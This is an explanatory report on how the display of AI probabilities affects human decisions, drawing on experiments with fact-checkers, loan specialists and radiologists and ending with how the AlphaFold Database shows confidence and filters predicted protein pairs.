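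Two details complicate the comparison. People who weren't shown individual probabilities were still told that 57% of the statements passed to them were true. This gave them the right starting point, though it couldn't help them tell one statement from another. The two policies also passed on slightly different statements, because Agarwal and colleagues chose the best cut-offs for each. People judged statements with AI probabilities from 33% to 69% when they saw the exact figures, and from roughly 40% to 67% when they didn't. The narrower range saved work, with people spending an average of about 16 seconds per statement when the system withheld its probabilities and 20 when it showed them, counting statements that took no human time.

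Uncertain predictions had little effect here because the curve is almost flat in the middle. People who saw "45%" were about as likely to be right as people who saw "60%", so showing them the exact figure did not help. Uncertain predictions did lower accuracy in the wildlife experiment, where volunteers saw only "animal" or "no animal", whatever the AI's level of confidence. Readers can tell from a figure close to 50% that they shouldn't rely on it, which may be why showing it did not lower accuracy here.

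When people decided every case, their accuracy was about 3.5 points higher if they saw the AI's exact probability than if they saw a constant 65% in place of it. Almost all of that benefit must have come from the confident predictions, given how little the uncertain ones contributed. People did as well with the three-level signal as with the exact probability, since the 0.2-point difference in the signal's favour is no more than chance. The signal's levels were the average scores of statements below 40%, between 40% and 68%, and above 68%. The measured curve is close to three straight lines that meet near those cut-offs, and pooling scores along a straight line loses nothing.

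The forecasts were accurate, with two exceptions. People who saw every exact probability did 1.2 points worse than the first group had. People who saw only the constant 65% did 1.6 points better than forecast, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were somewhat easier for people too. This is a weakness in the assumption, but its effect is small.

A designer who had relied on records of people working without the AI's individual predictions would have made a much less accurate forecast. From those records, the designer would have expected people to be right on 61% of statements in the lowest of the three groups and 74% in the highest. When people saw which group a statement belonged to, they were right on 73% and 78%. After the wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues gave the same warning about forecasting from past performance, and the method based on V(x) is one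 way to act on it.

### Why people lost to a confident AI

The fact-checkers did worse than the AI they were looking at. This seems to be more because they gave too much weight to their own judgment than because they gave too little to the AI's. Of the statements they declared certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they declared certainly true, 16% were false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two effects separately with a standard model of how people combine evidence. In terms of odds, the model is

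final odds = (odds from the AI)ᵇ × (odds from one's own evidence)ᶜ.

If true and false statements are equally common, and the AI's output and the fact-checkers' own evidence are independent, the correct weight for each is 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of about 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of about 1.6.

Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1, and a quick search suggests 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying the odds gives the correct answer, 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1 (63%), so the statement is probably true. The fact-checkers' weights give 44%, so they would call it false.

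In a more flexible version of this model, correcting only the weight people give the AI would raise accuracy by 0.1 points, while correcting only the weight they give their own evidence would raise it by 1.7, out of a possible 2.2. The exact split is less certain than the results for the five policies, because Agarwal and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

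People also made less effort when the AI gave a more certain probability. They spent about 40% less time on statements it put at 100% than on those it put at 50%. Across all statements, people spent an average of 45 seconds on each with the exact probability and 48 without it, and they used an outside source for 63% of judgments rather than 69%. The damage was slight, as the quality of people's own evidence fell noticeably only on statements the AI rated as probably false. On those, the evidence would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

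Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment with recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and a less precise one led to better decisions. That loss of effort was large enough to change the best policy, because a curve measured in that experiment would bulge upwards and pooling some of the probabilities would help.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of exaggerating an AI's confidence, for instance by reporting everything above 75% as 100%, to compensate if people give a confident AI too little weight. A designer who expected people to take the inflated numbers at face value would forecast 74.7% accuracy. Once people learned what the numbers really meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% forecast for honest probabilities, because inflation also discards detail.

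Richer forms of cooperation would not have helped much either. A computer that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's in the best possible way would have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for dividing the statements between the person and the AI.

### The same people with a stronger AI

In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues examine how the best policy changes when the AI is GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of mid-2026. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the curve they had measured in 2024.

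| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the exact probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share that people judge under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still judge about one statement in seven, but they would add less than half a point to overall accuracy, down from more than two points. Most of the statements they would judge are close to the cut-offs, where a person is hardly more accurate than the AI. Requiring a person to judge every statement would now lower accuracy by more than three points, whereas with GPT-4o it raised accuracy by nearly one.

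These are forecasts, since no one repeated the experiment with people. They assume that someone who sees "90%" from a much better AI reacts as the 2024 participants did to GPT-4o. Errors in the answer key also limit how high the measured accuracy can be. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, 12 were statements with a wrong or ambiguous label. Despite both problems, how a system displays uncertain outputs should matter less as an AI becomes sure of more cases, because fewer outputs will be uncertain.

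### Loan specialists and a yes-or-no signal

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found a clear advantage for a coarse signal. About 150 US loan officers, underwriters and processors, with an average of 12 years in the field, approved or rejected real applications from Home Credit, an international lender whose records showed whether each borrower had repaid on time. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

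Each participant judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. They saw the application alone, with the AI's probability of repayment, or with a message that the probability was above or below a fixed threshold.

| What specialists saw beside the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
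| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The signal at 50% beat the exact probability by 4 points and no AI by 6. The 4-point advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7, and it shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the applications. People shown the signal also took about three seconds less per application than those shown the exact probability. The exact probability was not significantly better than no AI.

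Coarsening helps by changing what people do with middling scores. Suppose the AI gives one group of applicants a 55% chance of repaying and an equally large group a 95% chance, and a specialist has a slightly poor impression of them all. The specialist still approves the 95% group and is right 95% of the time, but rejects the 55% group and is right only 45% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the specialist is shown only that each score is above 50%, and knows that 75% of such applicants repay, the specialist approves them all and is right 75% of the time. In terms of the fact-checking method, V(0.75) lies above the line between V(0.55) and V(0.95), so the curve is not convex.

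A yes-or-no signal works only if it separates the applicants worth approving from the rest. Correct approvals and correct rejections earned the same bonus, so the dividing line was a 50% chance of repayment. A 70% threshold would give the same "no" to an applicant with a 65% chance of repaying, who should be approved, and one with a 10% chance. Many specialists would have made this mistake if they had set the threshold, since they tended to choose one above 50% when asked for their ideal. They also disagreed about what they wanted to see, with 69 preferring the exact probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI.

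Dreyfuss and Hoong also found that, compared with no AI, men gained 9.5 points from the signal at 50% and women gained 2.6. They used each specialist's past decisions to predict that giving 45% of the specialists a different threshold would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points, but they did not test that prediction on new decisions.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The loan specialists saw the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. The AI had all of this information and more. Once the AI's probability was known, a specialist's opinion added no information about whether the applicant would repay. Whenever specialists overruled the AI, they were therefore more likely to be wrong than right, so any display that made them overrule it less often improved their decisions.

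The fact-checkers could open a web page. When the AI was at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their disagreement with it was often useful. Suppose the loan specialist's impression did contain enough new information to be right about 70% of the applicants who scored 55%. Showing exact scores would then give an average accuracy of 82.5%. A coarse signal that led the specialist to approve everyone would give 75%, which is 7.5 points lower.

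A calculation from the fact-checking data supports this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which display would be best for making people agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. It was a two-level signal that divides the statements at about 52%, almost the same as the one that worked for loans. When people have nothing to add to the AI's prediction, the display that makes them agree with it most also makes them most accurate.

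The wording may also have mattered. Every signal in the fact-checking experiment was a number, while the loan specialists read a message that began with "Yes" or "No", which is easy to take as an instruction. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a two-level signal on their participants, and Dreyfuss and Hoong did not express theirs as an average probability, so neither experiment shows how much of the 4-point gain came from the wording.

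The yes-or-no signal makes a score of 51% look the same as one of 99%. It shows the prediction but hides the uncertainty, which is the reverse of withholding uncertain outputs. The signal raised accuracy because the specialists had been too ready to dismiss weak predictions. But it would be dangerous with people who can catch the AI's mistakes, because they would no longer know which predictions to check.

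It was also a second-best solution, because the AI alone would have been right on 82% of the applications, eight points above the specialists' best result. Dreyfuss and Hoong keep people in charge because American lenders are accountable for their decisions under fair-lending law and must be able to explain them. Where the law does not require a human decision and people have nothing to add, automating the decision works better than showing people the AI's probabilities in any form.

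### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Experts who have extra information can still misuse an AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023) studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their readings on average. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve them.

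The radiologists' readings improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain, which the average doesn't show. A display that left out the uncertain predictions would have been better for them. The fact-checkers were almost unaffected by uncertain predictions.

The researchers trace the problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before the scan, and the same faint shadow separately leads the AI and the radiologist to estimate 70%. If neither has noticed anything else, the probability is still 70%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrives at 84%. The researchers show that underweighting alone would never make assistance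 harmful, but treating overlapping evidence as independent can.

This differs from the explanation for the fact-checkers, who overrated themselves. In the model described above, the radiologists' weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own reading, compared with the fact-checkers' 0.8 and 1.6. A possible explanation in the fact-checking paper is that professionals judge their own ability fairly well but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. This is a guess, since the comparison covers only one group of each kind and the two groups did different tasks.

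The practical conclusion was similar for both groups. For the radiologists, the best arrangement was to send most patients to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the prediction correctly with their own judgment, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who could see it.

### Learning from data which outputs to show

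A rule based on confidence treats all outputs with the same score alike. Giacchetta and colleagues try to find the individual cases on which showing the output will help. As explained earlier, they define the value of showing it as the fall in human error that it causes:

value(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

Here x is everything known about the case before anyone sees the advice, r₀(x) is the chance that a person gets the case wrong without the advice, and r₁(x) is the chance that they get it wrong with the advice. An example with invented figures shows how this differs from a rule based on difficulty.

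| Type of email | Error without advice | Error with advice | Value of showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to everyone | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Hard for people and for the AI | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| Convincing fraud that the AI usually spots | 40% | 15% | +25 points |
| Slightly odd but legitimate | 20% | 12% | +8 points |

A rule that shows advice on the hardest cases first would start with the second type and do harm. The best policy starts with the convincing frauds. If each type makes up a quarter of the emails and the system may show advice on half of them, it should also show advice on the slightly odd ones. It should stop there even if it may show advice on every email. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best possible policy in general is a threshold on the value, never set below zero.

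No one can judge the same email for the first time both with and without the advice, so the policy has to be learned from different people's judgments. If people are randomly assigned to see the advice or not, the two groups should be alike in every other way, and the difference between their error rates on similar cases estimates the advice's value. For the noisy photographs, the judgments with and without advice came from separate experiments, so part of the apparent value could reflect differences between the participants.

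A simple estimator trains one model to predict the errors of people who did not see the advice and another to predict the errors of those who did, then subtracts. Giacchetta and colleagues refine it by treating each possible true answer separately, because people make different kinds of mistake:

error = Σ (chance that the true answer is y) × (chance of a mistake if it is y).

Suppose that, among emails with a 30% chance of being fraudulent, people without advice miss half the frauds and wrongly flag 10% of the legitimate messages. Their expected error is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. If advice cuts the misses to 20% but raises false alarms to 15%, the expected error is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 16.5%. Showing the advice therefore lowers the expected error by 5.5 percentage points, despite the additional false alarms.

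Estimates of value are noisy, and a policy that trusts them can do worse than one that shows nothing. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the policy shows advice on a share b of cases, uses a threshold t, and has a typical (root-mean-square) estimation error of e, it can raise the overall error rate by at most

e√b − tb.

With an estimation error of 10 points, a threshold of zero and advice on a quarter of cases, the policy could add at most 5 points. Showing advice on fewer cases or using a stricter threshold reduces the possible harm.

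On the recorded judgments, the learned policy did best on the emails when it showed little advice and on the photographs when it showed a lot. On the photographs, it began to beat always showing the advice once it could show it on 70% of images. Its accuracy peaked at about 86% when it could show advice on 90% of images, only about a point better than always showing it. A simpler estimator, which used a single model for both groups of people, did badly on the emails. It estimated that showing the advice had a slightly positive value in almost every case, so it showed nearly all of it.

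The two later studies compared the learned policy with people's own choices about when to see advice. Each person judged 20 emails or 20 photographs, with advice available on up to 6 or up to 14 of them, whether the policy or the person chose which ones. The advice was a label for an email and a short list of likely categories for a photograph.

The policy's three-point advantage on the photographs was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but there was no clear advantage either way on the emails (p = 0.762). The more generous limit raised accuracy on the photographs from 74% to 83%. Accuracy on the emails rose from 81% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

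The email results may partly reflect that people made less use of advice they had not requested. Giacchetta and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the emails would have been 85% instead of 82% if the AI's label had replaced the person's answer whenever the policy showed it. The fact-checkers, too, would have gained by copying the AI on the right cases. However, copying was bound to look good because the advice was usually correct, and the studies were not designed to find out why people resisted it.

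Neither study included people who always saw the advice or people who never did. The studies therefore test who should choose when to show an output, but not whether new users do better with a selective display than with a full one or none. The only evidence on the second question comes from the judgments recorded earlier.

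## Predicted protein structures: what the AlphaFold Database shows and leaves out

The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), gives free access to over 260 million predicted protein structures. It handles uncertain predictions in two ways. For single proteins, it shows the whole prediction, however doubtful some parts are, and colours it by confidence. For pairs of identical proteins, added in March 2026, only the most confident 7% of predictions were given a searchable page.

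### A score at every position

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids and from related proteins in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. The output is a set of coordinates for the atoms, which software usually draws as a ribbon.

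AlphaFold has to assign a position to every atom, so the ribbon diagram alone is a poor guide to which parts to trust. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). *Monomer structure prediction*, part of a Cambridge training course, explains that a high score indicates accurate local geometry and a low score indicates an uncertain or disordered region.

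The "difference test" compares a prediction with an experimental structure. For one position, it takes the true distances to everything within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It finds the share of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four shares. If they are 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%, the position scores 77.5. When AlphaFold makes a prediction, it has no experimental structure to compare with, so it estimates what the score would be. A pLDDT of 80 is therefore an estimate of that score, not an 80% chance that the prediction is right.

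The database colours positions with a confidence score above 90 dark blue, those from 70 to 90 light blue, those from 50 to 70 yellow and the rest orange. Users can see the broad category at a glance and find the exact score in the file.

These colours describe only each position's immediate surroundings. Two halves of a protein can both be dark blue even when their placement relative to each other is a guess. AlphaFold reports that uncertainty separately, as a predicted aligned error (PAE) for every pair of positions. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, describe a fungal protein with an average pLDDT of 94.7. Even so, modelling two copies of it together reduced the uncertainty about how its parts fit together, which the colours alone would not have shown.

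### Why the weakest parts are worth showing

Hiding the orange stretches would remove useful information about the many proteins that contain intrinsically disordered regions, which have no fixed shape in the cell. No single set of coordinates could be right for such a region, so a low score is the correct result. According to notes from the University of Virginia, AlphaFold is unreliable on disordered proteins, but users can see this from its low confidence scores.

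In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), published soon after the database opened, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used low pLDDT to detect disorder on a standard benchmark. Low pLDDT was competitive with the best programs designed for the task, although nobody had trained AlphaFold for it.

The coordinates of an orange stretch are nearly worthless, unlike the uncertain prediction for the patient with a 20% risk of disease, which was itself informative. Almost all the information is in the confidence score. If the database cut these stretches out, a biologist would see a gap and not know whether the region was flexible or the prediction had failed.

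Low pLDDT does not always mean disorder, however. Han and colleagues give examples of two other causes:

- **A missing partner.** A protein called Eaf, from a slime mould, has an average pLDDT of 51 when AlphaFold models it alone and 86 when it models two copies together. Each copy supplies pieces that complete the other's fold, so the single chain has no complete fold to find.
- **Too little evolutionary evidence.** A protein from the parasite that causes sleeping sickness scored 68 with the usual set of related sequences and 80 with a better one.

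These cases were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how common each cause is, but they give examples of what a biologist can do with an orange region, such as modelling the protein with a likely partner or looking for more relatives. If the region were hidden, the biologist would have no reason to try these things.

### Teaching AlphaFold 3 to draw disorder

In earlier versions of AlphaFold, disordered regions usually appeared as long, loose loops around a compact core, so users could recognise them even in a figure printed without the confidence colours. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, put that visual warning at risk because it uses diffusion, a method that starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step until a realistic structure emerges. A diffusion model can produce a compact fold for a region that has none.

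Experimental structures do little to prevent a model from inventing folds in disordered regions. Experiments usually cannot locate the atoms of a region that keeps moving, so the published structure leaves them out, and the model has no example of that region to learn from. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson and colleagues report that they greatly reduced the invented folds by adding structures predicted by an older system, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. Those structures had loose loops in the disordered regions, and AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate them.

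The developers thus made uncertain parts of the output look uncertain, instead of relying on a number beside them. This fix addresses only one kind of convincing mistake. An EMBL-EBI course describes a 2024 preprint by Masters and colleagues in which AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules such as ATP in their natural binding sites even after mutations that should have prevented binding. The model seems to have identified the protein and reproduced what is normally there.

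### A filter for protein pairs

Many proteins work only when joined to others. Two copies of the same protein can form a pair (a homodimer), and so can two different proteins (a heterodimer). Han and colleagues at EMBL-EBI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Seoul National University and other institutions predicted structures for 23,441,822 homodimers, using proteins from 4,777 proteomes (a proteome is the full set of an organism's proteins). They gave 1,754,242 of the homodimers, or 7.5%, their own pages in the database.

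The developers' reason for the stricter policy is that pairs are harder to judge. In NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Protein Structure Prediction at Proteome-Scale*, they explain that pLDDT is a useful guide to a single protein, but that judging a pair also means asking whether the two chains plausibly touch at all and whether they touch in the right place. Narrowe and Elofsson (2026) point out in *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* that every version of AlphaFold mainly predicts a structure, so users have to infer from the structure's quality whether the proteins really interact.

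AlphaFold will still predict a structure for two copies of a protein together even if they never pair in nature. Each chain may be folded correctly and coloured blue, for high confidence, from end to end, so no loose loops reveal that the contact between them is false. The Cambridge course's chapter *Predicting protein complexes* warns that some predicted contacts are "geometrically plausible but biologically irrelevant".

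A pair had to meet three conditions to get a page:

- AlphaFold had to be fairly sure how the two chains sit relative to each other, with a score called ipSAE of at least 0.6.
- The chains themselves had to be reasonably well predicted, with an average pLDDT of at least 70.
- The backbones of the two chains could clash in at most 10 places. A clash means that two atoms are impossibly close together.

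The ipSAE score does most of the work. It starts from the predicted error e between a position in one chain and a position in the other, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

1 / [1 + (e/d₀)²].

Here d₀ is a reference distance that depends on the size of the region being compared. An error of zero gives 1, an error equal to d₀ gives 0.5, and an error twice as large gives 0.2. For each position in one chain, the score averages these numbers over the positions in the other chain that AlphaFold can place with some confidence, then keeps the highest average. If every error were the same size, a score of 0.6 would correspond to an error of about 0.8d₀. The score can be calculated in either direction between the two chains, and Han and colleagues used the lower result.

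AlphaFold's own score for the contact, ipTM, averages over the whole partner chain, including any disordered parts. If half of the chain is folded and contributes 0.9, while the other half is a flexible tail and contributes 0.05, the average is 0.475, even though the contact may be good. EMBL-EBI's webinar *Confidence metrics used in the AlphaFold Database multimers* explains that ipSAE reduces this distortion by concentrating on the part predicted with confidence.

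Each pair that passed has one of three labels, which Han and colleagues intended mainly for people who are less familiar with the scores.

| Label | ipSAE | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high-confidence | 0.8 or more | 972,625 | 55% |
| Confident | 0.7 to 0.8 | 438,879 | 25% |
| Low-confidence | 0.6 to 0.7 | 342,738 | 20% |

The labels are awkward, because a fifth of the pairs in a "high-confidence" collection are called "low-confidence" even though they passed a filter that removed more than nine in ten predictions. Some may be quite informative. One is a bacterial protein, MG101, that probably controls genes by binding to DNA. Its average pLDDT rises from 56 when predicted alone to 85 when predicted as a pair, which suggests that the pairing is real. But its ipSAE is only 0.63, so a cutoff of 0.65 would have excluded it. Han and colleagues attribute the low score to the absence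 of the DNA that would complete the assembly.

The label also applies to the pair as a whole. Kim and Perrimon (2026), in *LIVIA*, note that the database gives confidence scores but does not mark which positions form the contact. They built a free tool that retrieves a pair from the database and highlights those positions.

### What happened to the rest

The filter excluded about 21.7 million identical pairs from the searchable pages. On the day of the release, 16 March 2026, EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* said the lower-confidence pairs would be available "in the coming days", as a list and as a bulk download. It gave their number as 18 million and did not account for the other 3.7 million.

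Han and colleagues' manuscript indicates, though not quite consistently, that the data have been delivered. Its introduction says that the full set is "to follow", while its availability statement says that the pairs that failed the cutoffs are already on the database's file server with their scores. AlphaFold DB's *Downloads* page confirms that collaborators' datasets are distributed from that server in large archives, but does not list the datasets individually.

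Han and colleagues say that this arrangement supports large-scale computing while "reducing the risk of over-interpretation in routine biological use". In effect, it sorts users by skill. A research group that wants to train a model or test a new confidence score can get every prediction without repeating a calculation that EMBL puts at about 17 million hours of processor time. A biologist who looks up one protein sees only the predictions that passed. Finding a single withheld structure in an archive of millions takes some programming, which is a much higher barrier than the click that revealed the advice in Giacchetta and colleagues' studies.

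If a protein has no entry as a pair, a biologist cannot tell why from the missing entry alone. AlphaFold may have predicted the pair and scored it at 0.59, which would be a reason to investigate further; scored it at zero, which would be mild evidence against pairing; or never attempted it, which would be no evidence at all. The list of rejected pairs can distinguish these cases, but only for someone who knows that it exists and checks it. Adding the pair's score to the single protein's page, without the structure, would tell readers that a prediction had been withheld and avoid showing them a misleading picture.

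### What the main cutoff keeps and loses

Han and colleagues chose the ipSAE cutoff using 1,968 proteins that experiments had shown to form identical pairs and 2,211 shown to be single. They used only structures released after September 2021, to limit overlap with AlphaFold's training data. At a cutoff of 0.6, 85.9% of the proteins that passed were real pairs (the precision), and 65.5% of the real pairs passed (the recall). That means about 1,290 real pairs passed (0.655 × 1,968), out of about 1,500 proteins that passed in all (1,290 / 0.859).

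| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known pairs (1,968) | about 1,290 | about 680 |
| Known single proteins (2,211) | about 210 | about 2,000 |

For every false pair it admitted, the cutoff admitted about six real ones and lost about three.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what a mistake costs. Han and colleagues chose 0.6 partly because other researchers had used it and partly because of the F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall:

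F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 0.744 here, stays roughly level as the cutoff rises to 0.6, then drops sharply. F1 doesn't depend on what a biologist does next with a prediction. A laboratory about to start a year-long experiment might want a stricter cutoff, while a group screening thousands of candidates by computer might want a looser one. The bulk download lets the second group set its own cutoff.

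These rates are unlikely to hold for all 23.4 million predictions. One reason is that precision depends on how many of the proteins really form pairs, which was 47% in the benchmark. According to *An atlas of protein homo-oligomerization across domains of life*, about 45% of the proteins in one archaeal and one bacterial proteome join with copies of themselves, but only about 20% do in two eukaryotic ones. (Eukaryotes include animals, plants and fungi. Archaea are single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria.) If a share s of proteins form pairs, and the cutoff admits 65.5% of the pairs and 9.6% of the rest, then

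precision = 0.655s / [0.655s + 0.096(1 − s)].

When s is 45%, precision is 85%, about the same as in the benchmark. Precision falls to 63% when s is 20%, so more than a third of the admitted pairs would be false.

Those rates cannot have carried over unchanged. Even with s at 20%, a filter with those rates would have passed about 21% of the predictions, but only 7.5% passed. The other two conditions account for some of the difference, but the pLDDT condition excluded only about 15% of the data. The cutoff must be rejecting far more single proteins, real pairs, or both than those rates imply. If a fifth of the 23.4 million proteins (4.7 million) do join with copies of themselves, the database shows at most 37% of them, even if every pair it shows is real. This estimate is rough because the atlas covers only four proteomes, itself relies on AlphaFold predictions, and counts assemblies of more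 than two copies.

A likely explanation is that proteins with known structures are unusually easy to predict. Experimenters tend to succeed with compact, stable proteins, while the full set includes many that are long, are flexible or have few known relatives.

Narrowe and Elofsson ran a more demanding test. They left out proteins that closely resembled anything released before AlphaFold's training cutoff and kept only one protein from each group of similar ones, so that no large family could dominate the results. At a threshold that admitted 1% of non-pairs, AlphaFold found only 22% of the real identical pairs. Han and colleagues' cutoff admitted 9.6% of non-pairs, so the two results do not conflict. Together they suggest that a filter can exclude nearly all non-pairs only by also excluding most of the real pairs.

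The same study found that false pairs score well because their relatives often do form assemblies with copies of themselves, so AlphaFold's high scores seem to reflect what the family usually does. Narrowe and Elofsson then trained a simple model that combined AlphaFold's scores with information about how each protein's relatives assemble. On held-out proteins, it raised the share of real pairs found from 27% to 36%, still with 1% false alarms. Without the information about relatives, it brought no improvement. Raising the cutoff on AlphaFold's own score is a poor remedy for these mistakes, because AlphaFold makes them with high confidence.

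Precision in Han and colleagues' benchmark also measures only whether a protein forms a pair, not whether the predicted contact is in the right place. NVIDIA separately compared predictions for known pairs of identical proteins with their experimental structures, and about one in six had an incorrect contact. Some of those predictions would presumably fail the ipSAE cutoff, but a prediction that passes can still show the wrong structure for a real pair.

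The figures of 0.859 and 0.655 come from the March 2026 manuscript and may have changed since. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) describe the benchmark in October as having 230 identical pairs and 117 single proteins.

### Which proteins lose most

Pairs of identical proteins from bacteria and archaea passed the filter more than three times as often as those from eukaryotes, so the database's new pages cover much less of the biology of humans, animals and crops than of microbes. As in the wildlife section, a single cutoff affects different groups very differently.

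Biology explains some of the gap. If the atlas is right, proteins in bacteria and archaea join with copies of themselves a little over twice as often as eukaryotic proteins do (45% compared with 20%). Their pass rate is still at least a third higher than that difference alone would produce. Han and colleagues point out that eukaryotic proteins tend to be longer, with more separate parts and more disordered regions, which makes confident predictions harder. The atlas also relied on AlphaFold, so if it too missed eukaryotic pairs, the true biological difference is smaller and the filter accounts for more of the gap.

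The database probably also leaves out some proteins that assemble in groups of three or more. *High-Throughput Prediction of Protein–Protein Interactions Uncovers Hidden Molecular Networks* compared predictions with experimental structures of proteins that microbes use to make chemicals. Of 408 known pairs of identical proteins, 88% had an ipTM of at least 0.6. But 135 proteins that form larger assemblies often scored only around 0.6 when AlphaFold modelled two copies. Below that level, ipSAE dropped almost to zero. A protein that forms a ring of six could therefore fail the database's cutoff because the other four copies were missing from the model.

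The filter's bias was clearest for pairs of different proteins. Han and colleagues predicted 7,620,644 of these pairs, drawn from STRING, a database of evidence that proteins interact. Only 56,956, or 0.7%, met the three conditions. Pairs with stronger evidence in STRING passed more often, which is reassuring. But pairs whose two chains had similar lengths and sequences also passed more often. Han and colleagues had set the cutoffs using pairs of identical proteins, and suspected that these cutoffs favoured pairs that resembled identical ones. They called the 56,956 predictions "tentatively high-confidence" and held them back until they could recalibrate.

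Han and colleagues had good reason to worry about false pairs as well as biased ones, even though Narrowe and Elofsson's results make this decision look cautious. With 1% false alarms, AlphaFold found 81% of unlike pairs, compared with 22% of identical pairs. However, the false pairs in that test were proteins matched at random, and Narrowe and Elofsson cite an estimate that only 0.1% of random matches are real pairs. Among a million random matches, AlphaFold would therefore find 810 of the 1,000 real pairs along with almost 10,000 false ones, so only 7.5% of its finds would be right. Han and colleagues' candidates were better than random matches, but the team had not required strong evidence of interaction.

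The database has since added pairs of different proteins from another project. Han, Narain and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, predicted about 1.7 million pairs of viral proteins. In September 2026, the database added 5,279 pairs of different proteins and 2,749 pairs of identical ones, about 0.5% of the predicted pairs. As before, it provided searchable pages for the confident pairs and a bulk download for everything. Because viruses have so few proteins, the researchers could try every combination within each virus instead of relying on earlier evidence to choose candidates.

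### How biologists read the scores

Han and colleagues said they hid weak pairs to prevent over-interpretation, but they did not test how biologists interpret such pairs. They ran no experiment like the one with hospital clinicians, which compared people's decisions when weak predictions were shown and when they were withheld. The case for the filter rests on the developers' judgment about what users would do.

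Some evidence suggests that researchers misread confidence scores, though it concerns high scores. Sagadinov and colleagues note that researchers commonly select protein pairs with a fixed cutoff on the ipTM score, and often take a high score to mean a correspondingly high chance that the structure is right. They compared the scores with the experimental structures of 1,922 assemblies and found an expected calibration error of 44 percentage points for the strictest standard of contact quality and 8 for the loosest. A single score cannot equal both the probability of meeting a strict standard and the probability of meeting a loose one.

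They correct the scores with isotonic regression, which uses cases with known answers to convert each score to a probability. It fits a success rate to the known cases that stays level or rises as the score increases. If only 35% of the known pairs with scores near 0.8 meet the strict standard, a new pair with a score of 0.8 gets a probability of 35%. The order of the predictions stays the same apart from ties, so a selective system would withhold almost the same cases, but users would know what the numbers meant. On the same collection of assemblies, the correction reduced the error for the strictest standard from 44 points to about 1.

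The conversion did not transfer reliably to the AlphaFold Database. Sagadinov and colleagues applied it to 304 pairs from the database's benchmark that had experimental structures. It reduced the raw score's calibration error from 31 points to 8 at the strictest standard, but raised it from 9 points to 16 at the middle standard. Fitting a new conversion to the database's own pairs solved most of the problem, and about 30 known pairs were enough to bring the calibration error below the raw score's at the two looser standards. The database's maintainers could therefore replace "confident" with an estimated probability with little work, but they would need to check the estimate separately for groups such as eukaryotes, where the meaning of a score may differ again.

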